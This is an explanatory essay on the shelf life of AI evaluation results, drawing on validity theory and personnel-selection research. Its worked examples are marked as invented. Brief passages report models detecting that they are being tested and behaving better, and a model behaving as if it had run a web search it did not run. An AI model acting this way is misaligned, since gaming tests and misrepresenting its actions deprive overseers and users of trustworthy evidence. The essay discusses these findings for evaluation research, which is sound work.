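# How long AI evaluation results stay valid as users, comparison groups and standards change

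## What an evaluation result claims, and how it can expire

An AI evaluation is a structured test in which someone gives an AI system tasks or conversations, grades its responses and reports a score. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, define evaluation as assessing a system's output in a specific context, under specific constraints and usually for a specific purpose. In a safety evaluation, testers look for ways the system could contribute to harm, such as whether it could help a programmer with no hacking experience attack a power plant, or whether a determined user can get past its refusals. In an alignment evaluation, they examine whether the model itself does what its developer intends, even when it could get away with doing something else. Many tests serve both purposes.

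*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the main evaluation methods. In automated tests, a model answers questions and a second language model usually grades the answers against a rubric that human experts wrote. Agent tests give the model tools and a multi-step task, such as finding a piece of text hidden on a target computer. In red teaming, specialists spend hours trying to draw out a dangerous ability or break a safeguard. "Uplift" studies compare people using AI with people using only ordinary tools such as a search engine. Automated tests are the cheapest to repeat, and the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes them as increasingly central to how organisations compare models. But *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark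 Evaluations* (2026), a call for comments from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices for valid evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

The AI Security Institute calls an independent evaluation a "snapshot" of a system and thinks the science is too new for one to serve as a certificate. But companies and governments have to use these results to decide whether to release or restrict a model, and they then keep relying on them for months. The shelf life of a result is how long people may rely on it for a stated decision without a new check.

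### From a score to a decision

Gekker and colleagues recommend designing a safety evaluation by starting from the decision it will inform. The designers ask who will use the result and for what, describe a concrete way harm could occur, identify which model ability would make the critical difference, and set the level at which that ability becomes dangerous. Gekker and colleagues want this threshold settled at the design stage, because arguing about it after the scores are in does far more damage.

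An invented example shows what such a process delivers. A company is about to release a general-purpose chatbot. Its staff collect 2,000 sensitive conversations, on subjects like self-harm and abuse, 1,900 of them with adults and 100 with teenagers. Graders compare the chatbot's replies with the company's written rules. The chatbot handles 19 of the adult conversations badly (1%) and six of the teenage ones (6%), which makes 25 failures in 2,000:

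0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 6% = 1.25%

The company has set itself a limit of 2%, so the chatbot passes.

The evaluation result here includes the 1.25% figure, the system, test cases and grading standard that produced it, and the date of the evaluation. Published scores often lack those details. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which draws on 52 studies of good evaluation practice, finds broad agreement that reporting is one of the field's weak areas.

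Even a fully documented result falls short of what the company needs. The release rests on a larger statement, roughly "this chatbot will mishandle fewer than 2% of our users' sensitive conversations", and that statement concerns conversations nobody has had yet. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the step as a small formula:

M ∧ A → I

M is the measurement, A is a set of assumptions, and I is the inference somebody wants to draw. The simplest inference is from tested cases to new cases of the same kind. It is justified if the test data are independent of the model, so the developer has not trained on them, if the cases are drawn independently from the same distribution that will supply the new cases, and if there are enough of them.

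The chatbot's test does reasonably well on quantity. Allowing for sampling error, 25 failures in 2,000 suggest an underlying rate between about 0.8% and 1.8%, still under the limit. For the teenagers alone, with six failures in 100, the range is about 2% to 13%. The size of the sample doesn't change over time, but the other two conditions can lapse. Test conversations may leak into the training data of the chatbot's next version, and real users may stop resembling the mix of 95 adults to five teenagers that the company tested.

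Most decisions also need more than this one step. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) traces a typical chain from a model's benchmark answers, to the output of a product built on the model, to the work that remains after human review, to the consequences of using that work. Each link needs its own evidence. Even good evidence for two neighbouring links doesn't guarantee that they can be combined, because the studies may cover different systems, people or periods. The 2,000 chatbot conversations don't show whether replies that break the company's rules hurt people, or whether a 2% failure rate is tolerable, so somebody has to establish both separately.

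### Validity belongs to the interpretation

Psychologists and educational researchers have studied this problem in tests of people for about a century, under the name validity. The *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014), which the American Educational Research Association (AERA) publishes jointly with two other professional bodies, define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. By this definition, validity is a matter of degree, and it belongs to a particular interpretation and use of the scores rather than to the test itself.

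Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that a score depends on the questions, who answers them and the circumstances, so researchers have to keep checking whether its meaning carries over to other groups and settings. (Inferring that it carries over to similar but unstudied settings is called validity generalization.) He therefore called validity "an evolving property" and validation a continuing process. He applied this principle to scores for objects and institutions as well as people, so it could extend to chatbots, although he wasn't writing about them.

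The value of the invented chatbot's 1.25% result depends on how it is used. It is decent evidence for a release to the general public, but useless for a contract with secondary schools even on the day of the test, because the same data put the teenage failure rate at three times the limit. A result can also expire for one use while staying valid for another. A year after launch, the 1.25% may be poor evidence about the product then on sale but still the right evidence for an investigator who wants to know whether the launch was reasonable.

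Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh reject the definition in *Validity and Truth*. They hold that validity is a property of the test, and that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if and only if its scores measure that attribute. They object that calling an interpretation "valid" only means calling it true. However, they concede that the evidence researchers gather is for the interpretation. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore treat the two accounts as complementary, one about what validity is and the other about how anyone could establish it.

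The evidential account is more useful for judging how long a result stays valid, since a company acts on the evidence it has. Borsboom and colleagues' insistence on truth does guard against the mistake of assuming that a claim is false because the evidence for it has expired.

Theorists also disagree about whether validity should cover the use of a score as well as its meaning. Shepard (2016) defends the AERA definition because it treats interpretation and use as a single idea rather than a sequence of steps. If that is right, a score can lose its validity just because it is used for a new decision, even if the system and the test haven't changed. A theorist who separates meaning from use would say that the score keeps its meaning and only the new use lacks justification. I doubt the wording matters much in practice, because on either view someone has to re-examine the score before relying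 on it.

### Wrong, expired or beside the point

People who call an evaluation result "out of date" may be describing any of three situations, and each calls for a different response.

Some results are wrong from the start, and rerunning the same flawed test more often would not correct them. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a test meant to show whether a model can discover new security flaws. If the flaw appeared in the training data, the model may simply recall the solution, and the score would not measure discovery. Reynolds points out that a faulty rubric mis-scores the responses in hand, before anyone tries to generalize from them. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for a report by an international panel of experts, some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and alter their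 behaviour to match. A claim can also be wrong without a faulty test behind it. Reynolds recounts how vendors advertised legal-research tools as free of hallucinations, meaning invented facts or citations, based on how they had built the tools. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

Other results supported their claims when the tests were run, but have expired because something those claims depended on has since changed. The test itself may still be sound, and the remedy is to run it again, perhaps with new cases, but it is hard to know when. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concerns a written argument, based partly on tests, that Google DeepMind's models could not secretly pursue goals of their own. It recommends that reviewers of such arguments ask how long the argument is supposed to hold, and why.

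Finally, a result can still be true but no longer bear on the decision. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) distinguishes dated observations from present-tense claims. That GPT-4o scored 68% on some task in September 2024 is a dated observation that no later event can falsify, while "Large language models achieve 68%" is a present-tense claim about a population that keeps changing. Iacono calls how well a conclusion still holds after such changes its "claim currency", which he separates from the model's age. He checked 40 empirical studies published in the year to July 2026. In 35 of them, at least one of the tested model families already had a public successor when the study came out. The newest model in a typical study was about nine months old. Iacono picked the studies by hand for variety, so these figures can't be read as rates for the whole field. A successor doesn't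 make the old result false, but a reader choosing among current models needs different evidence.

A disappointing new score can mean that an earlier result has expired or that it was wrong all along. To find out which, testers have to re-examine the system as it was on the original date, using a better grader or better cases from the same period. If the old system also does badly, the first result was wrong. If it does well, something has changed since. This experiment is easy in principle, but it requires knowing exactly which system the original testers used, and only seven of Iacono's 40 studies gave a dated version or anything as precise. For the rest, both explanations would remain open.

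### Five things that can change

A result that was right when the testers obtained it can expire through a change in any of the following:

- Users and their requests. The people who use a system, together with the kinds of request they make, are its deployment population. If that population shifts, the test cases stop resembling the cases that matter, even though nobody has touched the model.
- The comparison group. Testers often read a score against the scores of others; the AI Security Institute uses human experts, non-experts or other leading models, depending on the risk. The others may improve, or drop out of use.
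- The behavioural standard, meaning the rule, specification or social expectation by which graders judge conduct acceptable. If the chatbot company rewrites its rules on self-harm, some of the 1,975 replies that passed might now fail.
- The system. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposal that nobody has yet tried out in practice, stresses that companies deploy a model along with its prompts, tools, permissions, data sources, memory and safeguards. A change to any of these can alter the behaviour that the test measured.
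- The test itself. Questions leak into training data, or a vendor updates the model that does the grading. A question can also become easier, or begin to measure something else, which specialists call item drift.

An evaluation result can expire for reasons outside the developer's control. For example, the AI Security Institute says that the discovery of a new way around safeguards might justify testing again, and anyone with access to the model can make such a discovery.

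*The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) describes the evidence behind a decision as decaying at a rate specific to each system, until it falls below the minimum the decision requires. This seems right, but the decay is much harder to quantify than to describe. Researchers have also given little attention so far to how long results stay valid. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorts 262 papers on validating AI agents by their main concern, placing 105 under behaviour and only 14 under validity over time.

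### Two meanings of "norm"

The comparison group and the behavioural standard are easy to confuse because "norm" can refer to either. In testing, norms are statistics about how a reference group performed. A child's 34 points on a vocabulary test mean little without the scores of other children that age. In ethics and law, a norm is a rule of conduct. AI evaluation requires both ideas, so it helps to call the comparison scores "reference norms" and the rules of conduct the "behavioural standard".

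The chatbot's 1.25% failure rate depends on a behavioural standard, because the company's rules define what counts as handling a conversation badly. It doesn't depend on reference norms, because nobody compared the chatbot with anything. A claim that the chatbot fails less often than trained helpline staff on the same conversations would need reference norms, and could become outdated if the staff improved. Neither kind of claim can replace the other, since a chatbot may outperform every rival and still break the rules if the rivals perform badly enough.

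The 2% limit is a third kind of thing, a cut-off that the company chose. But a cut-off can depend on a reference norm without stating it. Gekker and colleagues note that evaluators may define a dangerous level of ability as one that surpasses what attackers can already get elsewhere. The right level for such a cut-off changes whenever attackers' other tools improve, even if nobody revises the written number.

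## Carrying a result over to new settings

A company that sells one chatbot to hospitals, banks and schools would like to test it once and rely on the result everywhere. Employers have long wanted the same from hiring tests. If a reasoning test picks out good clerks at one insurer, a second insurer would rather not spend a year checking whether it works there too. Personnel psychologists, who study hiring, have argued for about a century over whether the second insurer has to check, and they developed a calculation to help decide.

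Their usual measure is the validity coefficient, the correlation between people's test scores and a measure of their job performance, most often a supervisor's rating. A coefficient of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, and 1 would mean they predict it perfectly.

### Why psychologists stopped repeating every study

Schmidt and Hunter (1998) recount in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* that by the 1920s, studies of the same test for the same job were producing quite different validity coefficients. Over the next two decades, psychologists came to believe that this was because the jobs differed in ways too subtle for a job analyst to detect. Under this view, called situational specificity, validity depends on the setting, so each setting needs its own study. Edwin Ghiselli, a leading defender of the view in the 1960s, knew that chance explained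 some of the disagreement between studies but thought real differences between organizations explained much of it.

Frank Schmidt and John Hunter challenged this in 1977. They pointed out that the studies were small, usually with 40 to 70 employees. If the true correlation is .20 in every workplace, coefficients from studies of 50 people will vary around .20 with a standard deviation of about .14, so coefficients near zero and near .40 will both be common, even when the jobs are identical.

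*Refinements in Validity Generalization Methods* (Schmidt, Law and colleagues, 1993) describes a way to separate the two views. If differences between settings cause the disagreement, repeated studies within one setting should agree. Two studies from the 1980s tested this and found that coefficients from a single setting varied about as much as coefficients from different settings usually did. Settings may still matter, but differences between them aren't needed to explain the scatter that had persuaded earlier psychologists.

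An employer with 50 clerks could learn little from its own study and more from the pooled results of other employers. For intelligence tests, Schmidt and Hunter could draw on an analysis for the US Department of Labor that covered over 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. If a test predicts performance regardless of setting, most employers can skip the local study. DeGeest and Schmidt (2011) note that employers had economic and legal reasons to care whether this was true.

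### The calculation

An invented set of 30 studies, each of 50 employees, shows how the method works. The coefficients average .20, with an SD of .16.

1. Average the coefficients, which gives r = .20.
2. Work out how much they would vary by chance. The expected variance is (1 − r²)²/(N − 1), where N is the number of people in each study. Here that is (1 − .04)²/49 = .0188.
3. Subtract this from the observed variance: .0256 − .0188 = .0068, an SD of about .08. Chance accounts for 73% of the variance.
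4. Correct for an unreliable criterion. Supervisors' ratings contain errors, which weaken any correlation with them. Dividing by the square root of the ratings' reliability undoes this. With a reliability of .60, the mean rises to .26 and the SD to .11.
5. Correct for restricted range. Researchers can observe performance only among people who got the job. If the employer hired high scorers, their scores bunch together and the correlation looks weaker than it would among all applicants. The corrected value is cr/√(1 + (c² − 1)r²), where c is the spread of applicants' scores divided by the spread of employees' scores. If c is 1.5, the mean rises to .37 and the SD to about .14.
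6. Report the mean, the remaining spread and the value that 90% of settings should exceed, which is the mean minus 1.28 SDs. Here it is .37 − 1.28 × .14 = .19.

Early versions of the method used each study's own coefficient in the second step instead of the average, which understated the role of chance. After fixing this and two other flaws, Schmidt and colleagues could attribute 82% of the variance in a large set of studies to artifacts such as chance, up from 70%. They listed six more sources of spurious variation they could not correct for, and concluded that the real variation might be close to zero.

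Other hiring methods vary much more. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, restate estimates that they first published in 2022. Structured interviews, in which the employer standardizes the questions and scoring, have a mean validity of .42, the highest on their list, but an SD of .19:

.42 − 1.28 × .19 = .18

One workplace in ten should therefore expect less than .18, and one in ten more than .66. Sackett and colleagues suggest that a cautious employer compare hiring methods by the low figure as well as the mean.

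### The disputed correction

In the invented example, the correction for restricted range raises the estimate from .26 to .37, more than any other step. Psychologists now disagree about whether they have been applying this correction properly.

Schmidt and Hunter estimated the validity of intelligence tests for predicting job performance at .51, while Sackett and colleagues estimated it at .31, and studies from this century suggest it is lower still. The difference comes largely from how they corrected for the narrower range of scores among people who were hired. In a predictive study, researchers test applicants and measure their performance later, so they can see how much hiring narrowed the range. In a concurrent study, as about 80% are, they test current employees, who were almost never hired with that test, so the range has usually narrowed only a little. Psychologists had nevertheless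 applied large correction factors from predictive studies to all the others. Sackett and colleagues recommend making no correction where there is no sound basis for estimating one.

Critics have defended the higher figure. Oh, Le and Roth argue that range restriction can be substantial in concurrent studies too. Sackett and colleagues agree, but only under conditions they consider rare, such as when an employer hired at most a tenth of its applicants using something very similar to the test. In *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, Cucina and Hayes argue that the .51 came from a test US employment offices used to guide jobseekers towards suitable work, and that for this purpose the relevant pool of applicants was the whole workforce. They also object to using supervisors' ratings to measure performance, and say that validity is still near .51 when researchers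 use work simulations or hands-on tests instead.

Cucina and Hayes may be right about career guidance, but that would not justify using the .51 for an ordinary employer, whose applicants are a narrower group. Their point about ratings is stronger, because it means that the "validity" of a hiring test depends partly on what the employer counts as good work. The episode also shows a risk of replacing local tests with pooled evidence. Psychologists applied a correction factor from one kind of study to another without checking that it was appropriate, and the resulting figure stood for more than two decades.

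### How much variation is left

Even with the right corrections, some variation between studies usually remains. Psychologists who reject situational specificity altogether must assume that this remainder comes from errors nobody could correct for. *Meta-Analysis and the Myth of Generalizability* (Tett, Hundley and Christiansen, 2017) tested that assumption on 741 pooled estimates from 24 published analyses. If the remainder were only error, sorting the studies into narrower groups, such as by type of job or type of test, shouldn't reduce it much. But it fell by 73.1% on average, which suggests that real differences between settings had produced much of it. Only 4.6% of the estimates met what Tett and colleagues considered rigorous standards for generalizing.

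Schmidt, Viswesvaran and colleagues (2017) reply in *A Failed Challenge to Validity Generalization* that they never made the claim being criticized. They carry the whole distribution over to a new setting, rather than the mean, and conclude from it that validity is positive and useful in most or all settings. On this account, the .18 for structured interviews is a success because it means nine in ten employers can expect at least some benefit.

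Both camps can be largely right because their claims differ in precision. Given the variation that Tett and colleagues found, an employer can still claim that structured interviews help to predict performance almost everywhere, but not that they have a validity of about .42 in its own company. The general claim is enough for an employer choosing between an interview and a coin toss. A chatbot company with a limit on its failure rate needs a precise claim, because knowing that its chatbot mostly behaves well in most places is of little use to it.

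### Ten deployments of one chatbot

The same arithmetic works for failure rates. Suppose a company runs one chatbot for ten customers and grades 400 conversations from each. The failure rates average 2%, with an SD of 1.5 percentage points. If every deployment had a true rate of 2%, chance alone would produce an SD of

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 400) = 0.7 points

Subtracting the variances leaves the real spread:

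√(1.5² − 0.7²) = 1.3 points

High values are the bad ones here, so the company adds 1.28 SDs to the mean instead of subtracting them:

2% + 1.28 × 1.3 = 3.7%

Roughly one deployment in ten has a true failure rate above 3.7%. If the company's limit were 3%, about one in five would exceed it, even though the average is well below the limit.

The factor of 1.28 assumes a bell curve, which doesn't quite fit rates close to zero. A skewed curve with the same mean and spread gives a very similar rate for the worst deployment in ten, about 3.8%, but puts the worst in a hundred at around 6% instead of 5%. The approximation is less reliable for rarer, worse deployments.

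In these invented examples, local tests are also more useful for the chatbot than for hiring. Sackett and colleagues note that a local study still has value when pooled evidence exists, and that statisticians have ways to combine the two. The simplest is to weight the local result by the share of total variance that comes from real differences between settings. In the hiring studies that share is only 27%, so an employer should rely mostly on the pooled result. For the chatbot it is 78%. If an eleventh customer's 400 conversations show a 4% failure rate and the pooled average is 2%, the best estimate for that customer is roughly 3.6%. Hiring researchers could do without local studies because those studies were small and noisy, but a chatbot company can grade hundreds of conversations in an afternoon.

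### Evidence from AI systems

Whether real deployments vary this much has to be measured. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a gap between how models perform in tests before release and in the real world. Two other 2026 publications quantify parts of this gap.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, scoring 60,112 responses. Each model answered directly and also inside three kinds of scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent. On average, two of the scaffolds lowered measured safety by less than one percentage point. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a task into pieces, gives them to separate copies of the model and merges the answers.

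The effect of map-reduce varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 15.5 points and DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15.1, while Llama 4 and Gemini 3 Pro each gained almost a point. Across the six models, the mean effect was about −7 points, with an SD of about 7. Each model's score in each condition is based on about 2,500 responses, so chance alone would produce an SD of little more than one point. Nearly all the variation is therefore real, and the average is a poor guide to how map-reduce would affect a seventh model. On one benchmark, for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8 on the same questions. Gringras concludes that developers have to test each configuration.

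But the drop is real only in the sense that chance didn't cause it. Many of the benchmark questions were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually left out the answer options when it split up the task. When Gringras put the options back, four of the five models retested recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost. Much of the drop therefore came from changes to the test rather than changes in the models' conduct. Schmidt and Hunter had said something similar about hiring studies. The company still can't use the bare model's score to describe the agent, but it should be slow to conclude that the agent is more dangerous.

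Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) come closer to a validity coefficient in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, because they compared predictions with what happened later. They took real ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in those replies. After release, they ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations.

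Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates correlated at .91 on a logarithmic scale, and predictions were generally within a factor of two to five. The .91 isn't comparable with the .42 for interviews, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others and much of the correlation comes from ranking them correctly. A tougher test is whether the simulation is more accurate than assuming that nothing will change. For the most recent release, GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that it was not more accurate on average than carrying over the previous model's rates. It did better mainly where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was more accurate in eight of those 11 categories. Carrying over an old result was therefore often fine, but nobody could have told from the old result alone where it would be wrong.

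The simulation's largest error was in predicting how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated software environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. Gringras's scaffold results similarly suggest that the software around a model needs as much scrutiny as its users. Neither study settles the ten-deployment question, because Gringras used benchmarks rather than live products, and Williams and colleagues studied only one consumer product, leaving out business customers and outside developers.

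### When a company may skip the new test

The calculation supports an argument for relying on old results in a new deployment. It needs four premises:

1. The deployments already tested are a fair sample of some kind of deployment, and the new one is of that kind.
2. The tests measured the conduct that matters, in the same way each time.
3. After allowing for chance, the failure rate that nine in ten deployments stay below is within the company's limit.
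4. The company can accept a chance of up to one in ten that the new deployment exceeds the limit.

If the limit in the invented example is 4%, the estimate of 3.7% appears to meet the nine-in-ten condition, so the company could take on its eleventh customer without a new test. But each premise is open to objection.

A fair sample is hard to get because companies tend to test where testing is easy. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists convenience samples and short artificial tasks among the main threats to generalizing. Someone also has to decide what counts as the same kind of deployment. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) argues that safety depends fundamentally on who is using a system and for what purpose, which would make "customer-service chatbots" too broad a class if some of them serve people in crisis. Hiring research had the same problem.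 Schmidt and Hunter's .51 was for jobs of medium complexity, and the figures ranged from .23 for unskilled work to .58 for professional and managerial jobs. A company can define the class more narrowly, but then it has fewer deployments to learn from. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) is pessimistic about generalizing at all, arguing that predicting such complex systems takes extensive evidence from a large variety of situations. That may be too strong for a narrow product, and if a new customer only has a different mix of familiar users, the company can reweight its old results.

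Consistent measurement is no easier to guarantee. Gringras found that switching questions from multiple-choice to open-ended form, and changing the scoring to match, moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. Comparing deployments also can't reveal an error that affects them all similarly. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) requires that a pass be evidence of an underlying safety property and not of "having learned to pass". When Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort transcripts, it identified at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. If a chatbot behaves better whenever it recognizes a test, all ten deployments may look better than they are by a similar amount, and the spread between them would stay small.

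The 3.7% estimate is uncertain because it rests on only ten deployments. Schmidt and colleagues call this problem second-order sampling error. With few studies, the estimated spread can be far from the true one even if each study is sound. In the invented example, if we treat the 2% average as exact, the one-in-ten figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 5.4%, so the company can't be confident that it is under 4%. Grading more conversations from the same ten customers would barely help, but using forty customers would narrow the range to roughly 3.3% to 4.3%. A spread calculated from ordinary failures also doesn't cover a very rare catastrophe. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of a million, let alone 4,000.

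The comparison with hiring makes accepting a one-in-ten chance look more harmless than it is. In the unlucky tenth of cases, an employer still gets a slightly useful interview, but a customer gets a chatbot that breaks the limit. A company with 300 such customers should expect this to happen to up to 30 of them. That may be tolerable for a tool that drafts marketing copy. The one-in-ten figure also applies only when the company knows nothing special about the deployment. A company that already knows its chatbot does worse with teenagers should test it again before selling it to a secondary school.

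## How well test validity has held up over time

Validity generalization pools results from many workplaces, which helps an employer judge whether a test will work in a new place. Whether the test will still work in ten years is a separate problem, and research on it covers two questions that are easy to confuse. Suppose an insurer gives a reasoning test to the clerks it hires in 2010. It may want to know whether those scores still predict the same clerks' performance in 2015. It may also want to know whether a test that picked out good clerks in 2010 will do so among the applicants of 2020. Huber, Kuncel and colleagues (2015), in *Validity stability across entering college cohorts*, call this carrying over from one cohort to the next "temporal generalizability".

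When an AI evaluation goes stale, the problem is more like that of the 2020 applicants than that of clerks who change as they learn the job. A released model stays as it was unless its developer updates it or gives it some form of memory, but new users arrive with new requests, and new versions replace old ones, much as one year's applicants replace another's. Studies that follow the same people are still useful here because they help separate the reasons a prediction fails.

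### Predicting the same people further ahead

In *Adding a Dimension*, Hulin, Henry and Noon (1990) gathered studies that measured people's ability once and their performance at least three times afterwards. The studies provided 54 series of validity coefficients, for tasks ranging from following a rotating target to flying an aircraft. The series lasted from eight minutes to nearly 22 years. They fitted a straight line to each series. The line fell in 44 of the 54, and the average decline from the first observation to the last was .15.

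Such a decline could be partly illusory if later performance measurements are less reliable or cover a narrower range. Hulin and colleagues had enough data to correct for both problems in 14 series, and the correction made the decline larger. The median corrected decline was .29. The mean was .60, but they thought one extreme value had distorted it. After dropping the largest (1.21) and smallest (.10) declines, they reported a mean of .45.

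The median is the safest of these three figures. The averages don't quite fit together, since dropping those two values from 14 would move a simple mean only from .60 to .59. A decline of 1.21 is also strange, because the test would have to predict performance well at first and later predict the reverse, unless the corrections were too large.

Hulin and colleagues also found an average correlation of −.80 between validity and time within each series. This correlation measures how steadily validity fell, not how far. A series that fell only from .30 to .29 to .28 would have a correlation of −1.

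The clearest exception came from law schools. At more than 20 of them, admission test scores predicted students' law-school grades less and less well over three years, but college grades predicted them as well at the end as at the beginning. Both were used to predict the same law-school grades, so those grades can't simply have become harder to predict.

Barrett, Alexander and Doverspike (1992), in *The Implications For Personnel-Selection Of Apparent Declines In Predictive Validities Over Time*, doubt that these results generalize far. They object that few of the studies were field studies pairing a selection test with a real outcome. Hulin and colleagues also used 23 series measuring how well people's early attempts at a task predicted their later ones, which Barrett and colleagues consider of limited relevance to hiring. Finally, they object that strict entry criteria excluded a large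 body of data from actual personnel selection.

This objection is a good reason not to apply the .29 to a hiring test, since an hour of practice on a laboratory task is little guide to how a clerk will perform in the fifth year on the job. It is a weaker reason to doubt the general direction of the results, because validity fell in most of the series and across very different tasks.

### Old scores or changed demands

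Hulin and colleagues discuss several explanations for the decline. A task may come to require different abilities as people get better at it. People's abilities may also change with practice, some more than others, so that a score from before training no longer describes them. Or members of a group may compare themselves with one another, leading the weaker ones to try harder and the stronger ones to ease off.

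In a 1974 experiment, Dunham tried to determine whether tests predict performance less well over time because the task changes or because people's abilities do. If only abilities change, a test taken after training should match final performance as closely as a test taken before training matches initial performance. The later test predicted final performance better than the earlier test did, but not as well as the earlier test predicted initial performance. Dunham concluded that changing abilities explained part of the decline, and found no support for changing tasks.

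Dahlke, Kostal and colleagues (2018), in *Changing Abilities vs. Changing Tasks*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion using data on students. They had up to four consecutive years of cognitive test scores from high school, followed by four years of college grades for the same people. They measured the effect of a score's age by comparing how well old and recent scores predicted the same year's grades, and the effect of changes in what earns good grades by comparing how well a single score predicted grades in different years. The age of the score made only a modest difference, while changes in what determined performance had a much stronger effect.

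When the demands on students have changed, a new score on the same test is nearly as poor a guide as the old one. Colleges could fix the problem by retesting if old scores were the main cause. Dahlke and colleagues studied students, so their result can't show which problem is more common with AI. It does suggest checking whether the demands have changed before paying for a retest. If a chatbot's users have started asking about something new, rerunning the original 2,000 conversations may just reproduce the original 1.25%.

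### Lower figures from newer studies

The broadest evidence on later cohorts concerns tests of general cognitive ability. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combines 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people. The average correlation with job performance was .16 before corrections and .22 after them. Estimates from twentieth-century studies were higher, at .31 (Sackett and colleagues) and .51 (Schmidt and Hunter).

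The test's estimated validity fell from .51 to .22, but .20 of that drop came from revising the statistical corrections to old data, so social change could not have caused it. Only the remaining .09 reflects a difference between older and newer studies.

Even the .09 gap may not mean that the tests' validity has declined. The newer average is too precise for chance to explain the gap, but the two estimates come from different collections of studies, not from one test tracked over time. Those collections may differ in their mix of jobs, tests and ways of rating performance. Cognitive tests predict performance less well in simple jobs, so if the newer studies included more of those jobs, the average would fall even if every test predicted performance in every job as well as before.

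Work itself may also have changed in ways that make cognitive ability less decisive. This would be real expiry from an employer's point of view, although there would be nothing wrong with the test. An employer hiring today should prefer the .22 in either case, as it comes from more recent workplaces. It should also expect variation. The corrected figures have an SD of .11 across settings, so nine in ten settings should exceed only

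.22 − 1.28 × .11 = .08

To tell decay in validity apart from a change in the mix of studies, researchers would have to keep using the same test in similar jobs with the same measure of performance. The closest research to this is on questionnaires about people's lives.

### Questionnaires that stopped working

Biodata, short for biographical data, is information about a job applicant's background, which employers usually collect with a multiple-choice questionnaire. The questions have covered hobbies, school grades, previous jobs and the size of the applicant's home town. Van Rijn explains in *Biodata* (1992) that these questions usually have no right answers set in advance. The employer compares the answers of its successful and unsuccessful employees, then gives points for the answers that distinguish them. These scoring rules are called the questionnaire's key. HumRRO's *Is Cognitive Ability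 the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, which summarizes Sackett and colleagues' revised estimates, lists a validity of .38 for biodata with this kind of key, compared with .31 for cognitive ability.

Such keys had a reputation for not lasting, with reports going back at least to studies by Dunnette and colleagues in 1960 and Wernimont in 1962. Van Rijn cites a case from a 1971 book by England in which a questionnaire's validity fell from .74 to .07 in five years. Its scores went from accounting for over half of the variation in the outcome to less than 1%.

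Van Rijn lists many possible causes, including changes in the applicants, the job, the labour market and the employer's idea of success. Any of these can make a sound key lose its validity. But the list also includes small samples and chance, which can make a key worthless from the start.

In *Scoring the Biographical Information Blank*, Telonson, Alexander and Barrett tested scoring keys for a consumer-goods company's 69-question form, which had 370 possible answers. They had sales figures for 38 salespeople and built the keys by comparing the answers of the best third with those of the worst third, about 13 people in each group. With so many answers and so few people, some answers will separate the groups by luck. When the researchers tried the keys on 92 other salespeople over five later half-year periods, the keys did no better than chance.

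Another key, which did better, gave points for answers that were rare among all 402 applicants and subtracted points where the answer logically suggested a poor salesperson. It was built without sales figures, so it couldn't pick up coincidences in the records of 38 people. It beat chance in every comparison, but not by much, and its correlation with raw sales was only .17.

There is no sign that the fitted keys ever worked, but an employer that had tried only those keys, and had first checked them a year later, might have decided that they were out of date. Researchers usually guard against this mistake with cross-validation, in which they immediately try a new key on people whose answers were not used to build it. This gives them a fair baseline for measuring any later fall. If England's .74 came from the same employees whose data were used to build the key, some of the drop to .07 was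 not a loss of validity over time.

### Questionnaires that lasted

Other scoring keys have stayed valid for a long time. Van Rijn describes a 1978 study in which Brown found a biodata questionnaire still effective after 38 years. Brown credited large development samples, strict secrecy about the key, and questions that the owners kept current. The test was therefore maintained over that period, not left unchanged.

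Rothstein, Erwin and colleagues (1990), in *Biographical Data in Employment Selection*, suspected that keys failed to travel between organizations because of how psychologists built them. Most keys came from a single employer, so nobody could notice which questions worked only there. Rothstein and colleagues used a different procedure for a questionnaire aimed at first-line supervisors:

1. They began with 128 questions, each with a psychological reason for including it, and gave them to 2,010 supervisors in six organizations.
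2. They kept a question if its answers were related to performance ratings in at least four of six overlapping analyses, and if they could explain the relationship in terms of the job.
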